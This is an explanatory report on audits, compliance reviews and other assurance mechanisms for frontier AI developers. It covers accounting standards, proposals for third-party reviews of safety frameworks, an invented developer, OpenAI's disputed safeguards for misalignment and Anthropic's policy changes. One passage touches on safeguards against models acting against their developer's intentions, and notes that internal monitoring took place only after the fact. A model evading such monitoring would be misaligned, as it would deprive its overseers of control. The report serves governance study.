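# Safety compliance reviews, audits and other assurance mechanisms for AI developers

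## What assurance is, and the terms used for it

A company that builds advanced AI models may say that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, that it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, or that it will stop work if certain risks appear. Assurance is justified confidence in such a statement, which someone who has examined the evidence gives to the people who rely on the statement. Audits, compliance reviews, certificates and outside tests of models all aim to provide assurance.

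Assurance is needed because the staff who test and secure a model know whether they did the work, while most other people have to take their word for it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) include among those who lack this information customers, rival developers, governments and the public, as well as the developer's own senior managers, board of directors and many employees. Directors who cannot tell whether tests took place cannot do much about a skipped one. Publishing more information would only partly help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore need someone who can examine the developer's work and report on it without revealing confidential information.

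### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have worked out the structure of such an examination in the most detail. Their general standard for it is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, so it can apply to an AI developer's conduct.

An invented developer, Northfield, releases a model named N-4 and publishes one sentence about it: "We ran all twelve dangerous-capability tests in our safety framework on N-4 before release." Northfield is the *responsible party* because it answers for the testing. The examiner (the IAASB's word is "practitioner") is an outside firm. The *intended users* are the people the examiner expects to use its report, such as a hospital group that wants to buy access to N-4. The *subject matter* is what Northfield's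 staff did to test N-4, and when. The *criteria* are what the examiner judges the testing against, here the framework's list of twelve tests and its rule that they come before release. The *evidence* would include test logs, dates, a digital fingerprint of the model version tested, and interviews with the testers. The examiner weighs the evidence and states a *conclusion* in a written report.

Northfield's published sentence is separate from the testing it describes. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference, including an omission, between such a sentence and the result of applying the criteria properly. If Northfield ran only eleven of the twelve tests, or ran all twelve on an earlier version of N-4, the sentence contains a misstatement. The examiner must then judge whether the error is material, which roughly means large enough to affect what a user would decide. A missing test of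 whether the model helps with biological weapons would surely be material, while a wrong date in one log probably would not.

In this example, Northfield measures its own conduct and the examiner checks the result, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. If Northfield published nothing and the examiner made its own comparison of the testing with the framework, that would be a direct engagement. In AI, some outsiders check a developer's findings and others produce their own.

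Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a developer did what its framework says, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the developer carries it out are good enough to control the risk. Northfield could pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review, because its twelve tests might be poor or its framework might permit the release of a dangerous model.

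### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, the developer examines itself, for instance through an internal audit team. In a second-party check, a customer or another organisation with a buyer's interest examines the developer, as when the hospital group sends its own security staff to Northfield. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the developer nor one of its customers.

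Each position has a weakness. Insiders see the most but also have the most reason to report good news. Brundage and colleagues observe that third parties may be free of that conflict of interest but often lack the access they need to assess the risk. Customers often need to be large to have the leverage to ask for access, and they usually keep what they learn to themselves. A third-party examiner is not necessarily independent, since the developer commonly chooses and pays the firm. The IAASB makes independence a separate condition, and an examiner must not take on the work if there is reason to believe that the independence rules will not be met. People who are not accountants may also use ISAE 3000, provided that they work under rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

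### Limited and reasonable assurance

An examiner always runs some risk of giving a clean conclusion on a statement that is materially wrong, and ISAE 3000 sorts engagements by how far the examiner reduces that risk. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the examiner reduces it to an "acceptably low level". In a limited assurance engagement, the examiner accepts a higher risk and does less work, though still enough to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The IAASB sets no percentage for either level and relies on examiners' professional judgement instead.

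At Northfield, an examiner seeking limited assurance might interview the head of testing, read the release checklist, and open the logs of three of the twelve tests. An examiner seeking reasonable assurance would open more logs and also look at Northfield's controls, which are specific, testable steps meant to ensure that a requirement is met. One such control might be a software lock that blocks a release while any test result is missing. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the examiner to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and to confirm that they are in place by doing more than asking the staff responsible. If the conclusion depends on the lock having worked, the examiner must also test whether it did. Even for limited assurance, an examiner who finds a sign that the statement may be materially wrong must keep gathering evidence until the doubt is resolved or confirmed.

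The wording of the conclusion shows which level of assurance the examiner gave. A reasonable assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion, Northfield ran all twelve tests on N-4 before release, in all material respects." A limited assurance conclusion is negative: "On the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Northfield's statement is materially wrong." It is easy to read too much into the negative form. Its value depends on how thoroughly the examiner looked, so the IAASB requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

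Accountants use the word "review" for limited assurance on financial statements and "audit" for reasonable assurance on them. ISCA, the professional body for accountants in Singapore, publishes guidance on when a review is unsuitable. In a complex entity such as a bank or an insurance company, questioning staff and analysing the figures may not reduce the risk enough, and an audit may be more suitable. An AI developer with many models, some of them used only inside the company, also seems complex, so the same caution plausibly applies.

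Examiners also follow set rules when evidence is missing or a developer's statement is wrong. Suppose Northfield refuses, on security grounds, to show the logs of two tests. If the effect could be material, the examiner can give a qualified conclusion (clean "except for" those two tests), decline to give any conclusion, or withdraw where the law allows it. If Northfield instead shares the logs and they show that it never ran the tests, the conclusion has to be qualified or adverse. An adverse conclusion means that the statement as a whole is wrong. If it is clear from the start that the developer's restrictions would rule out any conclusion, the examiner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. This rule matters for AI developers because they have real secrets to protect but can also use secrecy to avoid an unfavorable finding.

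### Safety frameworks, the usual criteria

Most outside checks of severe AI risk need a document to check against, usually the developer's safety framework, which is a published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, in the version that METR quotes, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Eleven frameworks describe security for model weights, and all twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and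 eight for halting development. Many also commit the developer to a schedule of tests, and all twelve mention internal or external oversight.

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company published one in September of that year. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, adds none to that count. Five of the nine had frameworks and were already among the twelve. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the index urged Mistral to publish a full one. Frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California's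 Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in response.

Even when a developer has a safety framework, checking compliance with it can be hard. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable before an assurance engagement can start. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but two competent examiners could disagree about whether the same safeguards achieve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and reports that vague commitments are common enough to make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. On its scale, a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the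 median.

Developers also change the criteria they are reviewed against. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. An examiner therefore has to establish which version applied on the day in question. A compliance review would not record a breach if the developer had already rewritten the commitment to allow what it did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

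The IAASB adds that the intended users must have access to the criteria. US government testing of new models currently doesn't meet that condition for anyone outside the process. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration was still keeping its testing framework confidential in September, and neither side had to publish results or even disclose that a review had happened. The hospital group therefore gets nothing it can use from these tests, though officials may learn a great deal.

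### The names for different checks

The table defines six terms that recur in discussions of AI assurance, as they are used in the rest of this report. The definitions of evaluation and verification follow Brundage and colleagues, who use "assessment" for work that involves either or both.

| Term | Meaning | Example at Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model, system or organisation | Setting N-4 a series of hacking tasks and scoring the answers |
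| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | Checking the logs to see whether all twelve tests ran |
| Review | An examination against stated criteria, often lighter than an audit | Comparing the release of N-4 with the framework, mainly through documents and interviews |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, usually more formal than a review | Making the same comparison under set procedures, with tests of the controls |
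| Certification | A statement by an outside body that a product or management system meets a standard | A certificate for Northfield's management of information security |
| Inspection | An examination of a particular item, site or process against requirements | A visit to the data centre that holds N-4's weights |

An evaluation alone gives no assurance that a promise has been kept. A score of 40% on hacking tasks becomes evidence only when somebody compares it with a threshold and can show that the test was sound. Certification differs from other forms of assurance mainly in that it produces a certificate, which a certification body normally issues after an audit. The certificate shows the public that the holder met the standard but gives little information about the margin.

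Nobody has standardised these words for AI. "Safety compliance review" is not a fixed legal or professional term, so a developer can use it for work of almost any depth. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against rules that a company sets itself, partly because "audit" tends to suggest legal duties and a higher level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define "audit" broadly enough to include such a review, but concede that the lowest of their four proposed grades of audit would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Under accountants' standards, an examination of Northfield's sentence would be a limited or reasonable assurance engagement, because "audit" and "review" there apply only to historical financial information.

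The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, uses a third set of terms. It divides third-party assessments by purpose: confirmation (checking the developer's own work), robustness (testing the same safety claims by different methods) and supplementation (lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks). It leaves auditing out of its scope and does not match its terms to existing standards. This matters most for supplementation. Outside specialists who design a test for Northfield's internal use may improve N-4 considerably, but in the IAASB's terms their work resembles consulting, which benefits the client and provides no conclusion for anyone else.

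Even a single agreement can be described in different terms. In the autumn of 2026, several leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes a duty to bring in an "external auditor", whom each company chooses and who needs no government licence. OpenAI describes its duty as "independent assessments of our safety controls" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which appears to concern the same accord. Whether an accountant would call those assessments an audit depends on the criteria, the access and the form of the conclusion, none of which either phrase specifies.

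## Third-party reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety framework

In their 2025 paper on third-party compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how to carry one out at an AI company. Such reviews were common in finance, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas, and two AI developers, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission them. The paper covers six design questions that a developer and its reviewer have to settle, including who does the review and what happens if the result is bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist.

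### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its framework as written, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough. Outsiders can do part of an adequacy review from the published text alone. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 0% for outside replication of its safeguard tests because the text never mentions any. A developer could therefore score zero even if it arranged such replication without promising it. Only a compliance review would reveal that a developer had promised replication and scored well but never arranged it.

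Some clauses make it hard to separate compliance from adequacy. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risks before release. A reviewer could treat this promise as procedural and check that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examined the safeguards and that the company's leaders approved them. Or the reviewer could judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, which amounts to an adequacy review. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A company could follow the procedure and still have insufficient safeguards, so readers of the final report need to know which the reviewer checked.

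### Why "review" and not "audit"

Homewood and colleagues call their proposal a review rather than an audit for three reasons. People typically use "compliance review" for voluntary standards, often an organisation's own, and "compliance audit" for legal duties, such as those of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Audits also tend to follow more formal or standardised processes, and they typically give a higher level of assurance.

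The legal distinction has weakened since the paper came out. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Under this definition, a check of the same clause against the same logs would count as an audit in January but not in December. Companies don't keep to the distinction either. OpenAI promised third-party audits of its security controls in its framework when that framework was still voluntary. Homewood, Dreksler and Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, later used "auditing" in Brundage and colleagues, whose definition covers checks of this kind.

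These reviews tend to be informal today because no standard procedure for them exists, but they could follow a formal one. In the most detailed design, the company breaks its framework into specific controls and the reviewer tests a random sample of them, a method that the paper describing it traces to finance.

The claim about assurance is the weakest of the three. A reviewer who interviews engineers, reads system logs and inspects code may well have more evidence than an auditor who checks policies and signatures under a formal standard. But assurance also depends on the reviewer choosing samples sensibly, following up contradictions and stating a conclusion that the evidence supports. Homewood and colleagues don't tie their proposal to limited or reasonable assurance, or to any set form of conclusion. A "review" that follows their design could therefore support anything from a vague endorsement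 to a firm opinion, and readers can learn very little from the label about which they are getting.

### Who reviews, and on what evidence

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm as possible reviewers. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte. Evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities. AI audit firms mostly check companies that use AI products and rarely check the developers of the underlying models. The ratings below are Homewood and colleagues' judgements.

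| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Experience of compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
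| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates well on everything, so the paper favours a team. A Big Four accounting firm could bring in an evaluation firm for its knowledge of AI, as the Big Four already hire outside experts for specialised audits. Working together would complicate contracts and make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. It is also unclear whether the Big Four would want to enter such a small and risky market. Unlike the other firms, law firms can offer attorney-client privilege, which can protect sensitive findings from disclosure. That may make a company more willing to open its files, though it does little for outsiders who want to know the result.

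The recommended pairing also creates a conflict. Elsewhere, the paper advises developers to pick a reviewer that doesn't sell them other services, such as model evaluations. The evaluation firms that know a developer best are probably those that have already tested its models. If the developer paid for those tests, the firm could lose a client by giving an unfavorable review.

The evidence a reviewer could use falls into four tiers. *Structural* sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, show how a company means to govern itself. *Procedural* sources, such as process documents, internal reports and approval emails, show whether the planned processes exist. *Operational* sources show what staff do from day to day. A reviewer might interview staff, read their message threads, sit in on meetings, or follow one piece of work from start to finish (a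 walkthrough). *Technical* sources, such as test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests, come from the models and the systems around them.

Structural evidence is easy and safe to share because a few senior people can hand over a small set of documents, but it doesn't let the reviewer see whether staff have stopped following the policy. Each further tier of evidence makes the findings more reliable but exposes more secrets. Technical evidence gives the strongest support, but some of it requires computing power and expertise that the reviewer may lack. According to the paper, safe access to model weights requires better privacy-preserving technology.

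Developers can be uncomfortable giving reviewers access to the operational tier. In November 2026, OpenAI took on outside assessors of its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Homewood and colleagues list both casual conversations and message threads as operational sources, and a reviewer would expect to learn about a skipped test from them.

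### From promises to checks

A framework is usually too general to check line by line, so the reviewer needs a way to make it measurable. The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily follow the results because each grade corresponds to a commitment in the published text, but two reviewers may grade a vague commitment differently.

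A *control framework* is more precise. For each commitment, the company writes down an objective (the required outcome) and the controls meant to achieve it. Homewood and colleagues give the mock objective that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) stays accurate after the model's release. Their five mock controls include assigning two named staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats it covers every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations.

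Controls tell staff exactly what to do, and a failed control shows the company what to fix. They cost more to prepare, and rigid ones may make it harder to respond to a new risk. Another weakness, which the paper does not dwell on, is that the developer, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review starts. If the controls are easier to meet than the original promise, the developer can pass every one and still break that promise. A careful reviewer would compare the controls with the framework before testing them.

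A *process maturity framework* grades how well a company runs a process on a five-level scale. For example, if a company commits to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds, at level one ("reactive") it makes few or no forecasts. At level three ("defined and managed"), it makes them consistently and uses them in decisions. At level five ("optimized"), its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters. Companies often aim for level three, and a company that reaches its target level counts as compliant. This method encourages steady improvement, but the paper concludes that it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company would have to define several levels when compliance requires only one.

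### What happens to the findings

A developer could keep the whole review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with planned fixes. Secrecy may make staff more open with the reviewer, but it gives outsiders no assurance. Announcing only that a review took place has a precedent in nuclear power, where plants can disclose that they have had a peer review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but the results stay confidential. A summary gives readers more information, but they may suspect that the company left out the bad parts. One remedy is for the reviewer to write the summary, as often happens in finance. A company can also share different versions with different readers, for example by giving a government body the details and the public only the main result.

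If the reviewer finds a breach, the company could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The delayed action might be training a new model, using one inside the company or releasing it. Homewood and colleagues advise choosing the key areas and the actions before the review, while its findings are still unknown. They would also let the company decide where it is noncompliant by selecting the findings it agrees with. A company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to accept a quick and inadequate fix.

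A company that schedules reviews ad hoc can wait until it expects to do well. Regular reviews prevent that, but staff may behave better for a few weeks around a known date. Events such as a model release or a serious incident could instead trigger reviews. Temporary good behaviour would then be useful, because it would come when the risk is highest. Companies would probably resist this arrangement, because a review could delay a release.

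The paper combines these options into three packages, with the expectation that companies will mix them within limits. For example, there is little point in hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts, and a reviewer can't test detailed controls using structural evidence alone.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
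| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Light control framework | Detailed control framework |
| Disclosure | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result; give key parties a summary | Publish a summary; give key parties the details |
| Response to a breach | Carry on as planned | Hold back some actions until a few key areas comply | Hold back some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
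| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two lighter packages as a first review. The minimalist one would be of almost no use to outsiders, because the reviewer would see mainly high-level documents and the company could decide afterwards whether to reveal the result. It may still be useful inside the company as a rehearsal. Of the three packages, the more ambitious one is the lightest that would give the public a result based on evidence of what staff did.

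None of the packages includes reviews triggered by events, which is a serious gap at the current pace of development. A developer can release several models in a year, and an annual reviewer would report on some of them long after customers started using them. By then the framework may also have changed.

### A worked example

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers. One clause provides for light tests of a model during development, at points such as "each two-fold increase in effective compute" and the end of each post-training phase. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Post-training is the later stage, in which developers shape a general model into a usable product. The clause also lists other occasions, but because it introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or",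 a developer could skip most of them and still claim to have complied.

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer from the previous section, adopts a firmer version: "We will run our dangerous-capability tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each post-training phase." Northfield turns this commitment into four controls.

| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The training system alerts the test team at each doubling and at the end of each post-training phase. | Alert records, and usage logs from which the reviewer recalculates the doublings |
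| 2. The team runs every test within five working days of the alert, on the version of the model that triggered it. | Dated results, and a digital fingerprint of the version tested |
| 3. The team tests a version without its usual refusals, and a second person checks a sample of transcripts for broken tasks. | Test settings, transcripts, the second person's notes, and an interview |
| 4. A named executive compares the results with the framework's thresholds and signs a decision about safeguards. | The signed decision, emails from the same week, and an interview |

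Controls 3 and 4 draw on other parts of METR's text. Without control 3, the team could run the tests so badly that a dangerous model appeared safe, and without control 4, nobody would have to act on the results. Northfield added the five-day limit itself. If the team tests on the sixth day, control 2 has failed, but Northfield may still have kept its published promise. The reviewer should report the late test and judge separately whether Northfield kept its promise.

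Northfield now trains a model called N-5, starting from a version it has already tested. By the end of the run, it has used 14 times as much computing power as the earlier version took. The total doubles three times along the way, at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting amount. Two post-training phases follow, so the reviewer expects five sets of tests.

In a *pass*, the reviewer finds five alerts and five sets of results. The fingerprints match, the dates fall within the limit, a second person has checked the transcripts, and the executive signed all five decisions. Interviews and emails are consistent with the documents. The reviewer concludes that Northfield kept its promise for N-5.

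There are no results for the third doubling. The engineers explain that other work had filled the test machines, and that the next set of tests found nothing dangerous. The explanation may be true, but Northfield still broke its promise. An adequacy review would consider whether the gap put anyone at risk. A reviewer who checked the records of only two of the five occasions, picked at random, would have had a 40% chance of noticing the gap.

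It is unclear whether Northfield complied. All five sets of results are in order, but during the run the engineers adopted a training method that gets 30% more out of the same computing power. If that gain applies to the whole run, effective compute reached 14 × 1.3 = 18.2 times the starting amount, so it passed a fourth doubling, at 16, and Northfield owed a sixth set of tests. Northfield's framework has no rule for counting such gains, and recording a pass would mean choosing an interpretation on Northfield's behalf. The reviewer should report that the clause does not settle the matter and ask Northfield to define effective compute before its next run.

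### A disputed clause at OpenAI

A similar problem arose over a real model in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. For models at that level, the table of requirements in OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

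The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company says the safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous on this point. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

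The text gives both sides some support. OpenAI's table includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards sets no such condition. However, another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which partly supports OpenAI's reading.

A compliance reviewer would have to test both readings. If the safeguards apply to every High model, OpenAI probably fell short, because it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact and acknowledges that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. If the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, the reviewer would have to decide whether the model had it, and "unclear" is easier to defend than "pass". OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model did not have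 this ability, but admits that it has no robust test for it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

An earlier review might have prevented the dispute. A reviewer turning this clause into controls would have had to ask whether autonomy was a condition, and OpenAI could have answered publicly before the launch. An explanation published with the model is less useful, because by then the company knows which interpretation would make it compliant. Later reviewers may face different wording, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the whole framework.

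### Evidence for the benefits

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make developers follow their frameworks more closely, and they cite research from other fields. Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005) found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Homewood and colleagues also claim that audits make staff more accountable to their peers and to the auditors, citing two studies of how audits affect misreporting (Cardinaels and Jia, 2012; Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues, 2021). They add that reviewers may hear things that managers have not. They base this on Tynan (2005), which studied how openly people speak to their superiors rather than to outsiders.

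The paper also claims that outsiders will trust an independent review more than an internal one, and cites Öhman and colleagues (2012), who asked auditors' clients for their views. Those outsiders include rival developers. Some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Proof that a rival is keeping its promises could therefore reduce the pressure to rush out an untested model. This argument is plausible, but the paper gives no example of this happening.

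Directors would receive a detailed account of any failures. Special bodies with a role in governing the company, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could receive it too. Employees could read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. Informing people inside the company may be the most dependable benefit of a review because it works even when the company publishes nothing, but it requires directors who are willing to act on what they read.

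None of these studies examined an AI developer. They suggest that a review would likely change how staff behave, but they can't show by how much, or whether the change would last in a company under strong pressure to release models.

### Objections and replies

A review gives more people access to a developer's secrets, and some of them may leak or misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite Benaroch (2021), which counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count is not specific to reviewers. They also say that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to reach customer data stored by the bank Capital One. They give no separate source for this account, so it is safer to treat the case as an illustration of the danger than as proof that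 reviews cause such thefts.

They reply that banks and defence companies already manage this risk. A company can vet reviewers as it vets new staff, record every file they open, give each person only the access their task requires, and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find security holes before a thief does. This seems a good answer for documents and logs. It is less convincing for model weights, where a single theft could do lasting damage, but a reviewer can check most clauses without access to the weights.

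Reviews also take money and time. Fees rise with the length of the work, lawyers have to check what the company hands over, and engineers spend hours in interviews. Some of these expenses are the same whatever the company's size, so they burden small developers most. The authors suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and running an internal review first, so that the company can fix obvious problems cheaply. They see internal reviews as a complement to outside ones, not a replacement. They don't estimate the total cost, so a developer cannot yet weigh it against the benefits.

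A review can also wrongly find that a developer is following its framework, which may falsely reassure directors and the public. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep large clients, and the pressure is greater for a small firm that depends on one developer. Homewood and colleagues respond that reviewers have reputations to protect, and that a developer can reduce the risk by supplying enough information and avoiding firms that have other business with it at stake. Much of this depends on the developer's good faith. These safeguards work best when the reviewer writes the public summary and lists the evidence that the developer withheld.

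Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Many also have money at stake. The paper cites an experiment with internal auditors by Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) for the finding that people may be dishonest as a group when they share a reward. A successful model launch that raises the company's value is such a reward. Legal risk may also discourage employees from speaking up, because a record that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could count against the company in court.

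The paper proposes anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear statement of what staff may tell the reviewer. It also suggests paying bonuses for compliance, which could backfire. If a whole team loses its bonus when the reviewer finds a breach, its members have another reason to hide breaches, and the experiment the paper cites points to that danger.

The hardest objection to answer is that many promises are too vague to break. Anthropic's 2025 framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which no conduct could violate. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with if-then commitments, which specify the condition that triggers an action. They also recommend that reviewers list every clause that needs a clearer definition. But the developer writes the framework, and each clause it tightens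 gives the next reviewer another way to find it in breach. A company that expects a published review may therefore prefer to keep its promises vague, unless customers, regulators or the reviewer's own report make vagueness embarrassing too.

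## Anthropic's change from compliance reviews to external review of risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, after a year under the first version, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published four lapses. It had finished its latest round of dangerous-capability tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's sample tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's best performance, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required between current models and a dangerous level of ability.

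An outside compliance reviewer could have found the late tests by comparing two dates. Comparing the policy with the test records would also have revealed the new autonomy tasks, though the reviewer might have had to record that result as unclear because the clause itself was unclear. A reviewer could see from the test settings that the elicitation techniques were missing, but only one who knows how to test models would think to look, and judging how far the scores understated the model's abilities takes technical expertise. Assessing the buffer needed even more judgement. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. A compliance reviewer would have recorded a breach, whereas a technical reviewer might have asked why the policy required something that Anthropic could not do.

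Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it changed both its practice and its rules. Version 2 of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months because, according to Anthropic, the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. That explanation may well be right, but Anthropic was judging a deadline it had missed, and no outsider checked the explanation with the people who ran the tests.

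### The promised compliance review

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess "whether we adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". The review would cover procedure, not substantive outcomes. Anthropic expected to adjust the list of commitments over time because nobody had done such a review of its policy before.

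Anthropic does not appear to have published any review under this clause. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, so on a yearly schedule at least one review was due by about mid-2026. The clause did not require publication, so a review may have taken place in private. It also did not specify who would choose the reviewer or what the reviewer could see.

Homewood and colleagues found one other developer that had made such a promise, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. The promise is evidence of what G42 intended in 2025, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer has since examined the company's conduct.

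### Risk reports under version 3

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, drops that unconditional promise. It separates the plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It also introduces risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its models and its safeguards, and provides for outsiders to review these reports. External review is an addition to the yearly compliance review, which the new version still promises in nearly the same words. Only external review has produced public results so far.

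Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus any internally used model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It considers at least four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each threat, Anthropic presents evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, describes its safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. It must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose any published safety goals it missed and noteworthy cases in which its practice differed from what the previous report described.

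The policy now contains two outside checks, which it specifies in very different detail.

| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Anthropic keep the policy's main procedural commitments? | Does the report contain enough information, and is its reasoning sound? |
| Timing | About once a year | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
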